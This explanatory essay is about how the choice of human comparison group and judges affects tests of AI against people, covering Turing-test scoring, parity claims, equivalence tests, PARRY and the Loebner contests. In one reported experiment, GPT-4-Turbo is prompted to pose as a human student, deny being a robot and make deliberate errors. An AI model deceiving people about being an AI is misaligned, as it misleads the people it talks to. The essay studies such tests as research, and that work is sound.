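# How the Human Comparison Group Shapes Tests of AI Against People

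## How a human comparison group enters a test of AI

In many tests of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers give a machine and a group of people the same kind of task and compare the results. These comparisons are the basis for claims that a chatbot passes for a person, that a translation program matches professional translators, or that a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) diagnoses better than doctors.

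The people an AI is tested against are the *comparison group*, and their measured performance or behaviour is the *human baseline*. A claim that an AI is "better than doctors" means little unless the reader knows which doctors were tested and under what conditions. They may have been trainees or specialists, and they may have had reference books or only ten unpaid minutes at the end of a shift. The same AI can do better than one group and worse than another.

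### Three kinds of comparison

A machine passes an *indistinguishability test* if judges cannot reliably tell it from a person. The best-known example is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes an *interrogator* who questions two hidden *witnesses*, a person and a machine, and must say which is which. The machine is meant to mislead the interrogator and the person is meant to help, so a bored or playful human witness makes the test easier for the machine. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. The 70% threshold and the five-minute limit come from that prediction, and an organiser can choose others. Researchers often report results as a *win rate*, the share of paired comparisons in which the judge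 picks the machine over the person. The machine's win rate is 30% if the interrogator is right 70% of the time, and 50% if the interrogator is guessing.

A *parity claim* is a claim that a machine's output is as good as that of a stated group of people. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) explicitly defined human parity in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. *Raters*, people who judge the quality of outputs, score a set of machine translations and the corresponding human ones. Under this definition, the machine has reached human parity if the scores show no statistically significant difference. Hassan and colleagues point out that this ties the result to one particular set of human translations.

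An AI can perform as well as people and still be distinguishable from them. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of people and programs that mislabel images equally often but in different ways. Passing for human doesn't guarantee good work either, since a chatbot that perfectly imitates a careless typist will pass but would be a poor choice for drafting a contract.

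The third kind of comparison uses an *expert baseline*, set by people chosen for their skill. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, the organisers recruited 24 researchers who had worked in the relevant fields, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They paid each one to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts then attempted each task with the same time and computing budget, and the better attempt became the baseline, a much higher standard than the average result of people recruited through an advertisement.

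### The comparison group and the judges

Most of these tests involve two groups of people, which are easy to confuse. The comparison group produces the human answers, and the judges, who may be interrogators or raters, assess answers. Changing either group can change the result.

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) changed only the judges. They showed new readers 500 transcripts of earlier Turing tests, half with human witnesses and half with machines. The original interrogators, who had asked the questions themselves, had been right 64.8% of the time. Undergraduates who only read the transcripts were right 48.6% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4, also acting as a reader, was right 36.4% of the time. The undergraduates judged the most convincing GPT-4 witness to be human 78% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the actual humans. Changing the judges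 therefore changed the result, though some of the drop in accuracy may come from who the readers were, since the undergraduates came from a psychology department's student pool and the original interrogators had been recruited through social media.

Zhang and colleagues found a wider gap between reading conversations and asking questions. Judges who read finished conversations averaged 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. When judges could ask a person and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, their own questions, they identified the machine every time. The models are old and the topics differed between the two set-ups, so these effect sizes will not carry over to current systems.

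Medical tests add another role for people, because someone has to decide what the right answer was. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with two intensive care specialists at predicting which patients would lose blood supply to part of the brain in the days after a bleed. Three other doctors, who did not see the predictions, decided by majority which patients had in fact suffered this. If the two specialists had also judged the outcomes, the study would have measured them against their own opinions.

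### Two senses of "standardized"

Researchers like to say that a comparison group is standardized, and the word covers two unrelated properties.

A human comparison group can have *common conditions*, meaning that everyone in it gets the same instructions, time, tools and incentives. It can also have *conformity*, meaning that the people in it behave alike. Either property can occur without the other. Students in an examination hall work under common conditions but can write very different essays, while customer service staff in different cities, with different tools and hours, may answer a complaint in nearly the same words. The two properties can also affect each other. For example, an instruction to reply in one formal sentence is a common condition that makes the replies more alike.

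Test designers must also decide whether the AI should work under the same conditions as the people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing general intelligence, recommends giving both the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an ongoing dispute between researchers who want identical procedures and others who would adapt the procedure to each. The dispute arises from the difference between performance, what someone does on a given task, and competence, the ability the task is meant to reveal. A model or a person can fail because the format is awkward, and the same format may be more awkward for one than for the other.

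Small mismatches between the conditions for people and for AI can change a test's result. The undergraduates in the transcript study read 50 conversations in a row and grew more accurate as they went, while GPT-4 saw each conversation separately. When Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of 50 in a row, with its earlier verdicts still in view, its accuracy rose from 36.4% to 58%. Answer scales also affected the result in Ay and colleagues' study. Their main analysis found GPT-5.5 no worse than the specialists, within a set margin, at all three stages of the illness. When they put both sides on equally fine scales, the finding held for the two later stages but not for predictions from the first day's data.

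### How conformity changes what a judge can see

A simplified indistinguishability test can show what conformity does. A judge sees two answers, one from a person and one from a machine, and has to pick the person's. The answers differ systematically in only one feature, such as informality, and people are more informal on average. Informality follows a bell curve around each side's average, with the same standard deviation (spread) for both. The judge picks the more informal answer.

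Call the distance between the two averages the gap, and let

d′ = gap / spread.

The judge is right whenever the person's answer happens to score above the machine's. The difference between the two scores also follows a bell curve. Its average is the gap. Its standard deviation is √2 times the spread, because the variances of two independent answers add. So

accuracy = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a gap of 1 and a spread of 1, accuracy is Φ(0.71), or 76%. The table varies the two quantities.

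| What changes | Gap | Spread | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| Answers become twice as varied | 1 | 2 | 64% |
| People move halfway towards the machine | 0.5 | 1 | 64% |
| People move halfway, and answers become half as varied | 0.5 | 0.5 | 76% |
| People stay put, and answers become half as varied | 1 | 0.5 | 92% |

A machine is harder to identify when people vary, because an odd answer might have come from an odd person. The machine becomes easier to identify if people grow more alike around their own habits, and harder if they drift towards the machine's habits. When both happen at once, the effects can cancel exactly, as in the fourth row. Whether a uniform comparison group helps or hurts the machine therefore depends on which habits its members share.

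The equal-spread assumption affects this result because it narrows the machine's answers along with the people's. If only the people change, moving halfway and becoming half as varied while the machine's spread stays at 1, accuracy is 67%, between the two values in the table. This figure comes from replacing the common spread with a combined one. According to *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020), the resulting index is √2 times the z-score of the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a score separates two classes, with 0.5 for no separation and 1 for perfect separation. *Task-Based Optimization of Computed Tomography Imaging Systems* (2015) explains for readers of medical scans that the AUC equals the share of correct choices in a forced choice between two cases.

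When the spreads differ, the judge's method also matters. Suppose the people and the machine have the same average informality, but the people's answers vary half as much. A judge who still picks the more informal answer will be right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Given the same answers, a judge who picks the one closer to the shared average will be right about 70% of the time.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish two ways a judge can fail. In a failure of encoding, human and machine answers overlap so closely that no clues distinguish them. In a failure of readout, the clues are there but the judge misses them. Their judges saw pairs of answers, one from a person and one from GPT-5, to questions about short stories involving deception or irony. Human judges were only slightly better than chance at picking the human answer, with a d′ of 0.27,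 while GPT-5 scored 2.01 on the same pairs. (The study calculates d′ without the √2 correction, so these values do not fit the formula above.) A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors separated the two sources with 92.5% accuracy, which suggests that the human judges' failure was largely one of readout.

Zhao and colleagues also filtered the comparison group in that experiment, keeping only fully correct answers so that judges could not spot the person by a mistake. In the earlier round, with GPT-4, that left 295 of 400 human answers and 119 of 120 machine answers. The precaution was sensible for their purpose, but it meant that the human answers the judges read were more accurate, and presumably more alike, than the full set.

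### Expertise, and how the researchers combine people

Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Scored individually, they set a baseline of 70%. If they vote, the majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), which raises the baseline to 78.4%. A machine that scores 75% does better than each person but worse than the majority vote. The same data can therefore support the claim that the machine outperforms people or the claim that people outperform the machine, depending on how the researchers combine the people's answers.

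The gain from voting depends on the three people making independent errors. If they all learned the same wrong rule and miss the same questions, the vote stays at 70%. Conformity can therefore lower a group's score even when no individual gets worse. Voting also helps only when people are right more than half the time. Three independent people who are each right 40% of the time get only 35.2% by majority vote.

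Using the best human attempt at each task, as *TasteVal* does, also raises the baseline. If two experts each solve half of the tasks, and their successes are independent, the baseline is 75%. A machine that solves 60% would outperform each expert but fall well short of the baseline.

Experts also differ in how well they perform. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three classes of heart risk. Their individual agreement with the reference answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their pooled agreement was 0.52, which five of eleven language models matched or exceeded. A model scoring about 0.6 would beat the pooled figure but fall far below the best clinician.

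Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting what percentage of them a system outperforms, rather than setting a single bar. This reflects the variation among people, but the result still depends on which group is chosen, since a system at the 90th percentile of adults in general might be near the bottom among specialists.

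### Effort

Suppose a test has four options per question, and everyone in the comparison group could score 90% with reasonable care. If a fifth of them click at random instead, they will average 25%, and the human baseline will be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 25% = 77%. An AI that scores 80% would then surpass this measure of human performance, even though it scored ten points lower than the people who tried.

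The average score doesn't show whether some participants clicked through the questions carelessly. A group that mixes careful and careless people can have the same average as one in which everybody scores about 77%. Individual scores reveal the difference, and facts about the group also help. Developers who follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the organisers recruited them and what resources they could use.

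Low effort can also put machine output into the human comparison group. Hassan and colleagues observed that paid online workers who were supposed to translate from scratch often used a translation program, with or without editing the result. Testing an AI system against such translations partly compares it with another machine.

### "No significant difference"

Claims that an AI performs as well as people often rest on a study that found no statistically significant difference between them. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A result may fall short of that threshold because the AI and the people perform equally well, or because the study was too small or the scores too scattered to reveal a real difference.

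An interrogator who gets 18 of 30 identifications right has scored 60%, which is not significantly better than chance. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracies that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 42% to 75%. The result is therefore compatible with a machine that nobody can detect and with one that is identified too often to meet Turing's 70% mark. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* likewise criticizes several early announcements of success for relying on trials too small to show how an average interrogator would do, including the 2014 announcement that followed the program Eugene Goostman fooling 33% of judges.

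*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists’ Support* reports average accuracy scores on clinical questions of 2.35 for the weakest model, 3 for the strongest, and 2.81 for senior physicians. No model differed significantly from any group of physicians, so both the best and the worst model would have achieved parity under the 2018 definition.

Pooling studies does not always settle how AI compares with physicians. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, combined research on models available up to mid-2024, so the results do not describe current systems. They found no significant difference between AI and physicians overall. Physicians were 9.9 percentage points more accurate, but the confidence interval ran from 2.3 points worse to 22.0 points better. AI was significantly less accurate than experts, by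 15.8 points. It was only 0.6 points less accurate than non-experts, but the interval, from 14.5 points in AI's favour to 15.7 points against it, is too wide to show that the two were equal.

Treating "no significant difference" as parity creates a perverse incentive, because a smaller study, or a comparison group with a few people who click at random, makes a machine more likely to be judged equal to people who are in fact better.

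An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that the machine and the human group perform similarly. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the usual procedure, known as two one-sided tests. Researchers first set a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, say 5 percentage points either way. They then test separately whether the data rule out a machine that is worse by more than the margin and one that is better by more than the margin. If the data rule out both, the two sides are equivalent within the margin. In practice, researchers can check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly inside the margin.

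If people score 80% and the machine 79%, with 50 independent answers on each side, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +14 points, and a test with a 5-point margin fails to show equivalence. With 1,000 answers on each side, the interval runs from −2 to +4, and the test shows equivalence. For the non-expert physicians in Takita and colleagues' data, the 90% interval would be roughly −12 to +13, so one could call AI and non-experts equivalent only by treating a 13-point difference in diagnostic accuracy as unimportant.

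Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, explains that running both a difference test and an equivalence test can give four results. The two sides may differ, or they may be equivalent. They may also do both, when a very large sample reveals a real but trivial difference. If the data show neither, the result is inconclusive. For an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when the true difference is zero, a study needs 70 observations per group if the margin is half a standard deviation, and 1,713 if it is a tenth. Few groups of doctors are that large. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* put 90 questions to a panel of five physicians. Their results are appropriately described as a reference point for how hard the questions are, not as a test of superiority or equivalence, given the panel's size.

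The margin is a judgement, and it can be generous. Ay and colleagues ran a one-sided version, a non-inferiority test, in which the model only had to be not much worse than the specialists. They set the margin in advance at 0.10 AUC. The specialists scored between 0.712 and 0.764, and guessing scores 0.5. A model could therefore have an advantage over guessing 38% to 47% smaller than the specialists' and still count as non-inferior. Ay and colleagues defend this margin for a tool that assists a doctor, but accept that other uses may call for a stricter one.

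## Turing's original comparison and an experiment that ran it

Most Turing tests use a conventional pass mark, such as 50% or 70%. Turing's own paper suggests setting the mark with a second game, played only by people, whose result the machine has to match.

### A man who poses as a woman

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a game for three people. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and must decide which is the man. The two sit out of sight, and their answers are typewritten so that the interrogator can't judge by voice. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. If asked about his hair, he might reply that it is shingled, with strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. She can insist that she is the woman, but the man can make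 the same claim.

A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would now "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. This question was part of his replacement for "Can machines think?"

The human baseline in this comparison is how often men deceive the interrogators. If men fool them in 40% of their games, the machine has to fool them in 40% of its own. The men are attempting a skilled imitation rather than behaving naturally. They may be trying it for the first time, and some will be bad at it.

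Turing knew that a test of imitation could be unfair to machines. He wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Likewise, a machine might think, but fail the test because it thinks differently from a person. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine passes anyway. He expected such a machine to imitate human weaknesses, for example by making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

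### What counts as passing

Some pages later, Turing changes this set-up so that the machine plays against a man instead of a woman, but he does not say what the interrogator must now decide. His 70% forecast comes shortly afterwards. Readers differ on how these passages fit together.

On the usual reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, the interrogator has to tell a person from a machine, and the game between the man and the woman only introduces the idea. The hidden person is the human baseline and competes with the machine for the interrogator's vote. This reading does not specify a pass mark. Some accounts listed in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science take one from the figures in Turing's forecast, and others compare the machine's performance with chance.

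The philosopher Jack Copeland agrees that the machine has to pass as a human being, not specifically as a woman. In his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, he cites a 1952 broadcast in which Turing said that the machine has to "pretend to be a man", and a 1951 text on whether a computer can "imitate a brain". Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges had dismissed the man-woman game as a "red herring", but Copeland uses it to set the score the machine has to reach. Diane Proudfoot, also a philosopher, scores the test the same way in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, where a machine does well if it fools the interrogator "no less often" than the man does.

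Copeland used this reading against the 2014 announcement that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. In HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, he argued that the organisers had mistaken a forecast about the year 2000 for a pass mark. Turing said in 1952 that a machine would need at least another 100 years to pass, so he can hardly have thought that fooling 30% of judges for five minutes was enough. Even if he had changed his mind since 1950, the question he posed that year, with its "as often", contains no fixed percentage either.

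Susan Sterrett finds two tests in Turing's paper and takes no position on which one he intended. In *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test* (2020), Sterrett prefers the one in which the machine takes over the man's task exactly. The man and the machine each try to pass as a woman, in separate rounds, and the researchers compare their success rates. If the men succeed in 1% of rounds and the machine in 3%, the machine has done better, even though interrogators nearly always caught both. Sterrett likes this test because the man and the machine face the same difficulty. Each has to notice when a habitual answer would reveal the pretence, suppress it and invent another. In the usual test, only the machine has to do this, while the person can answer normally.

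Sterrett's argument doesn't depend on gender. Her other example is *To Tell the Truth*, a television game in which impostors pose as someone with an unusual life. One impostor, posing as a professional sponge diver, knew little about sponge diving but had a good idea of what the panel would accept. When a panellist asked which living things were dangerous to him, he mentioned sharks and barracuda, then added that nothing was really dangerous. He won three of the four votes.

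To see how much the choice of reading matters, suppose interrogators are wrong in 40% of the games between a man and a woman.

| Reading | The machine poses as | Interrogators must be wrong in at least |
|---|---|---|
| Usual, with Turing's forecast as the mark | a person | 30% of games |
| Usual, with chance as the mark | a person | 50% of games |
| Copeland | a person | 40% of games |
| Sterrett's preferred test | a woman | 40% of games |

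A machine that fools interrogators in 35% of games meets only the forecast mark, while one that fools them in 45% meets every mark except chance. The last two marks depend on how well the men play. If the men are half-hearted or clumsy and fool interrogators in only 20% of games, the machine needs only 20% to meet those marks.

Sterrett argues that comparing success rates also tends to reduce the effect of the interrogator's skill, since a sharp interrogator lowers both rates and a gullible one raises both. But interrogators who catch everybody, or who guess throughout, will give man and machine equal scores however different the two are. An interrogator can also be good at spotting one kind of impostor and bad at spotting the other. Someone who uses chatbots every day may recognise a machine within two sentences but have no idea how to tell a man from a woman in writing.

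It is also debatable whether the game should control for the interrogator's skill. Proudfoot's *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) treats the game as an experiment on the interrogator. On this view, Turing held that calling something intelligent depends partly on how people respond to it, so the game should measure the response of an average person with no expertise in machines.

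### What the hidden person is told to do

Every version of the test includes a second witness, alongside the impostor, who is what they claim to be. In *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, Robin Hill, who works on the philosophy of computer science, reports finding no discussion of the instructions this person gets. Hill asks whether the hidden human may refuse personal questions, lie, dismiss a mathematical puzzle as silly, or sulk. Above all, Hill asks whether this person has an objective, so that they can win or lose. Hill argues that if the answer varies from one Turing test to the next, nobody is running a conscientious test.

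Turing gives the woman the objective of helping the interrogator, so she wins when the interrogator is right. Hill doubts that honest, neutral answers help much once the impostor is a machine, because the interrogator already knows roughly how people talk and learns little from one more example. To be useful, the hidden person would have to work against the machine, perhaps by reading its answers and pointing out their flaws. But anyone with an objective will start to manoeuvre and stop just being themselves. Hill also considers keeping both witnesses unaware of the test, as when a teacher reads a student's paper, but then the purpose of the second witness is unclear.

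These instructions can change a verdict. The machine has a harder time when the hidden person tries hard. But when the woman tries hard in the game between people, the man has a harder time, which lowers the pass mark on Copeland's scoring. Organisers who motivated the helpers in only one of the games would shift the result without changing the machine. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the human player's age or linguistic ability can also make the machine's task easier or harder.

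### Both games, without a time limit

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, ran both games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and scored them by Copeland's rule. They started with 42 games of each kind and 210 people. They discarded two games because OpenAI's servers failed and eight because a participant had misunderstood their role, which left 37 games of each kind and 185 people. They lost almost one game in ten to misunderstanding even though everyone had to answer a question about their role before starting, so Hill's concern about instructions evidently matters in practice.

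The interrogator sat alone with two laptops, one for each witness, and first practised on a bot with a few stock replies. There was no time limit, but the interrogator had to wait for a witness to reply before sending that witness another message. The interrogator gave a verdict by sticking notes on the laptops that read "computer" and "human" in one game and "man" and "woman" in the other. Psychology students received course credit and the others a voucher worth 10 New Zealand dollars, but the hidden people got no prize for playing their assigned role well.

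Turing said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines, so Temtsin and colleagues kept people from the computer science and philosophy departments out of the machine's game. By the same logic, they kept psychology experts out of the game between the man and the woman.

The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model. Its prompt, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation, described it as a human student at the university. It was instructed to choose a unisex name, answer in formal language in up to two sentences, seldom ask a question back, and deny being a robot. It also had to avoid staying on one topic for too long and make frequent grammatical errors. The instructions included a pause before each answer to simulate thinking and typing, but a language model cannot do this on its own because the surrounding software decides when its text appears.

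| | Man poses as woman | GPT-4-Turbo poses as human |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications | 16 of 37 (43%) | 36 of 37 (97%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 29% to 59% | 86% to 99.5% |
| Median duration | 1,453 seconds (24 minutes) | 717 seconds (12 minutes) |

The men fooled 21 interrogators, and GPT-4-Turbo fooled one. The model failed by every standard discussed above, including the lenient one taken from Turing's forecast. The sample is small, but the confidence intervals calculated from these counts are far apart, so the result is reliable for this model with this prompt.

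It is much weaker evidence about language models in general. In the simplified test described earlier, where people are more informal than the machine, telling the machine to write formally widens that gap. The prompt may well have done the same here if the students chatted informally, as students usually do. GPT-4-Turbo is also an old model, and later models have passed a five-minute test.

Temtsin and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and earlier reports of success to their test having no time limit. Interrogators did want more than five minutes, since only 4 of the 74 games ended that soon. But the earlier tests they cite also used different prompts, and some had a single hidden witness. They also found no significant effect of duration on whether interrogators were right, though this doesn't show that time makes no difference. Interrogators were right in 36 of 37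 of the machine's games, so accuracy barely varied. They also chose when to stop, so the easy cases probably ended early. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to assign different limits at random.

### How firm is the 43%?

The men's result did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.413). Temtsin and colleagues conclude that, under conditions like theirs, testers could skip the game between the man and the woman and use 50% as the benchmark, which would save a good deal of work. This is a mistake, because the lack of a significant difference does not show that there is no difference. The true rate at which interrogators identify the men could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 59%. A better machine that interrogators identified in 55% of games would pass on Copeland's scoring if their long-run rate for men were 59%, but fail if it were 43%. If the true rate for men were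 exactly 50%, researchers would need about 215 games, or 645 participants at three per game, to have an 80% chance of confirming that it is within 10 percentage points of chance.

The interrogators were right in only 43% of the games. Taken at face value, this means a machine would have to fool them in 57% of its own games to pass. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would fool them in only 50%, and would fail. A passing machine would have to seem more human than the person beside it. This is possible, since readers in the transcript study judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human more often than they did the real people, but it is an odd requirement. Chance alone could also have pushed the men's success rate above 50% in so few games.

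The students in the two games also differed. In the game between the man and the woman, 55% studied computer and data science and the average age was 27. In the game with the machine, 42% studied psychology and the average age was 22. These differences are very unlikely to explain a 54-point gap, but they could easily shift a baseline by five or ten points, which would matter for a machine that scored close to it.

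A more basic uncertainty is whether the men's success measures skill at imitation, as it is supposed to in Turing's comparison. Men and women at the same university may write so similarly in a text chat that interrogators can't easily tell them apart. A man who only hid his sex would then do about as well, and the baseline would reflect that similarity rather than skill. A third set of games could separate the two explanations by having the men chat as themselves, hiding that they were men but not trying to sound like women.

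## When the people compared behave alike, or like machines

A chatbot can pass for a person without being good at imitation, just as the men in the Canterbury experiment may have passed for women. It can do so if the people it is compared with behave much as it does, or if the judge believes that such people do. Both have happened in tests of chatbots since the early 1970s.

### PARRY and the paranoid patients

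The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues at Stanford University built PARRY, a program that played a paranoid patient in a typed psychiatric interview. According to Colby and Hilf (1972), *Can Expert Judges … Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients from a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?*, PARRY searched each sentence from the interviewer for patterns that its builders had classed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. A malevolent pattern, such as a remark that the patient belonged in a hospital, raised internal scores for fear, anger and mistrust, and PARRY picked a ready-made reply to match. When it found none of these patterns, it replied with a question about what the interviewer meant, continued the topic or started a new one.

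A program makes those last moves when it cannot interpret the input, but in a paranoid patient they look like symptoms. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) quotes an interview in which a psychiatrist asked PARRY why it had brought up the underworld. PARRY replied by asking what information the psychiatrist had on the underworld. The psychiatrist, who did not know that the patient was a program, took this for evasiveness, "common with paranoia in my experience".

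For the main test, eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a hospitalised paranoid patient by teletype. Colby and Hilf didn't tell them about the program, to keep them from asking irrelevant questions. They then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, explained that one interview in each pair was with a program, and asked which one. They did the same with 100 computer scientists, in case psychiatrists knew too little about programs to recognise one. For a further test, described in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973), Colby and Hilf made a version of PARRY that gave its usual replies in random order, whatever the interviewer typed.

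| Readers | Program | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | PARRY | 21 of 41 (51%) | 36% to 67% |
| Computer scientists | PARRY | 32 of 67 (48%) | 36% to 60% |
| Psychiatrists | Random version | 34 of 69 (49%) | 37% to 61% |

The last row shows that readers found a program that ignored every question about as hard to pick out as PARRY, so the first two rows are poor evidence that PARRY modeled paranoia well. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) retells a joke about this by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Weizenbaum announced a model of infantile autism that responded just as he said a patient would, "not at all", and could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

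The transcripts did contain clues. Colby and Hilf asked 400 more psychiatrists to rate the two "patients" on twelve traits, without asking which was the machine. PARRY scored significantly higher on failure to understand language, thought disorder, bizarreness, anger, mistrust and suspiciousness. The real patients scored higher on delusions, averaging 3.06 against PARRY's 1.51. Judging by how much that difference varied among the 37 psychiatrists who rated it, a reader who always picked the more deluded speaker as the human would have been right about 78% of the time. So the readers who guessed missed a usable clue, a failure of readout in Zhao and colleagues' terms, though nobody had told them that the program was the less deluded of the two.

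An earlier result in PARRY's favor was an average of two versions of the program, neither of which matched the patients. In 1971, Colby and colleagues asked 41 psychiatrists to rate how paranoid each speaker was. Fifteen gave the program the higher final rating, 20 gave it to the patient and 6 gave a tie, which Colby and colleagues took as support for PARRY as a simulation. But the more paranoid version outscored the patient in 11 cases and lost in 2, while the weaker version won 4 and lost 18. Colby and colleagues were pleased with this difference because it showed that they could turn the program's paranoia up and down.

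The human group consisted of only four patients from one locked ward, chosen by its head, and one of them took part four times. Several sessions did not take place because a patient couldn't or wouldn't participate. Colby sat beside the patients and typed for any who were unable to. An assistant corrected the interviewers' spelling in messages to PARRY but not in messages to patients, so the conditions differed slightly. Colby and Hilf acknowledged a larger weakness in 1972, writing that their model would fail if expert judges could do the interviewing themselves.

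### The Loebner contests

Colby entered another program in the first Loebner contest, at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. Hugh Loebner had offered an annual prize for the most human-like program. The organisers knew that no program could pass as human in an open conversation, so they restricted each terminal to one topic. They also banned "trickery or guile", so judges had to talk as they would to another person.

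Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as a referee, thought these rules ruined the contest. The winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic. Most of its output was nonsense, often the judge's own words with the pronouns swapped, which counted as whimsy. Shieber called this trick "PARRY's finesse". When he asked Weintraub how to unmask the program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program would repeat it later, and then asking the same question repeatedly, but the rules forbade both.

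The topic limit applied equally to the people and the programs, but it favoured the programs because it removed most of the questions that people and programs answer differently. In the simplified test described earlier, removing such questions narrows the gap even though the machine has not improved.

Ten judges each talked to six programs and two people for about seven minutes. Two more people were supposed to take part, but their equipment failed. Judges called a program human in 8 of 60 verdicts (13%), and five of those eight were for Weintraub's program. They also misjudged one of the people, Cynthia Clay, a writer whose topic was Shakespeare. One judge decided that no human could know as much about the plays as she did. Shieber counts three judges who took Clay for a computer. In *Turing Test, Etc* (1992), Seibel, who interviewed Clay, counts two. The contest's director, Robert Epstein,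 also counts two. That makes 10% or 15% of the 20 verdicts on people, about the same error rate as for the programs.

Mistaking Clay for a program could also raise the programs' score. The organisers had told judges that people operated at least two of the terminals, and after the equipment failure people operated exactly two. A judge who rejected one of the two people therefore had to accept at least one program. Epstein replied that this could have forced an error in only two cases, though there were only eight in total.

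The organisers recruited these judges through a newspaper advertisement and wanted people without computing expertise. Seibel reports that the interview included a chat with ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitates a therapist by turning statements into questions. Although ELIZA ran on a laptop with no wires connecting it to anything, more than half of the applicants said it was a person. One judge, Rose-Ann San Martino, talked to Clay first and couldn't tell whether Clay was a person or a program, because she didn't yet know how well a program could converse. After talking to a few programs, she found them easier to spot because they repeated themselves and didn't answer questions.

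The next contest had topics such as abortion, custom cars, bad marriage and pets, and several judges again mistook a program for a person, according to Education Week (1993). The organisers had dropped the topic limit by the late 1990s, but a program could still adopt a persona. The 1998 winner posed as a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island who was using the web to call for help, according to *Human-Computer Conversation*, a survey of the field.

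### People taken for machines

Many other people have been mistaken for machines, as Clay was. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who organised Turing tests at Bletchley Park in 2012 and at the Royal Society in London in 2014, collected such cases in *Human misidentification in Turing tests*, where they call the mistake the *confederate effect*. It happened to Warwick himself. He and Shah report in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* that none of the six interrogators who talked to him classified him as human. In one conversation he alluded to *The Good Life*, a 1970s British sitcom. The interrogator evidently didn't know it, couldn't follow his replies, and judged him to be definitely a machine.

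Another hidden person said that they had no name, couldn't recall ever working or going to school, and had never been to Bletchley Park, where they were sitting. The interrogator decided this was a machine, and Warwick and Shah find the decision defensible. The organisers contributed to this mistake. They paid the hidden people nothing and asked them to be themselves without giving away their identity or personal information. A cautious volunteer who follows that instruction closely ends up sounding like a program with no personal history.

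Colby's group had noticed something similar in informal experiments forty years earlier. Ordinary judges couldn't tell a program with a limited grasp of language from a person who joked, played games or otherwise ignored what the interviewer expected, as many volunteers do unprompted.

Brian Christian, a writer with a background in computer science and philosophy, tried to behave unlike a chatbot. He was one of four hidden people in the 2009 Loebner contest, which by then allowed any topic, as the University of Washington's *Siri, Can I Be More Human?* (2016) recounts. The contest gave prizes to the most convincing program and the most convincing person. The organisers advised Christian just to be himself, but he studied chatbots instead. In an interview with The Paris Review, he said that programs of the time treated each question separately and relied on stock small talk, so he tried to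 link his answers together, finish the judge's sentences and volunteer details from his life. Asked about the weather, he would say it was grey and rainy and add that he lived in Seattle, so he was used to it. He won the prize for the most convincing person, and no program passed.

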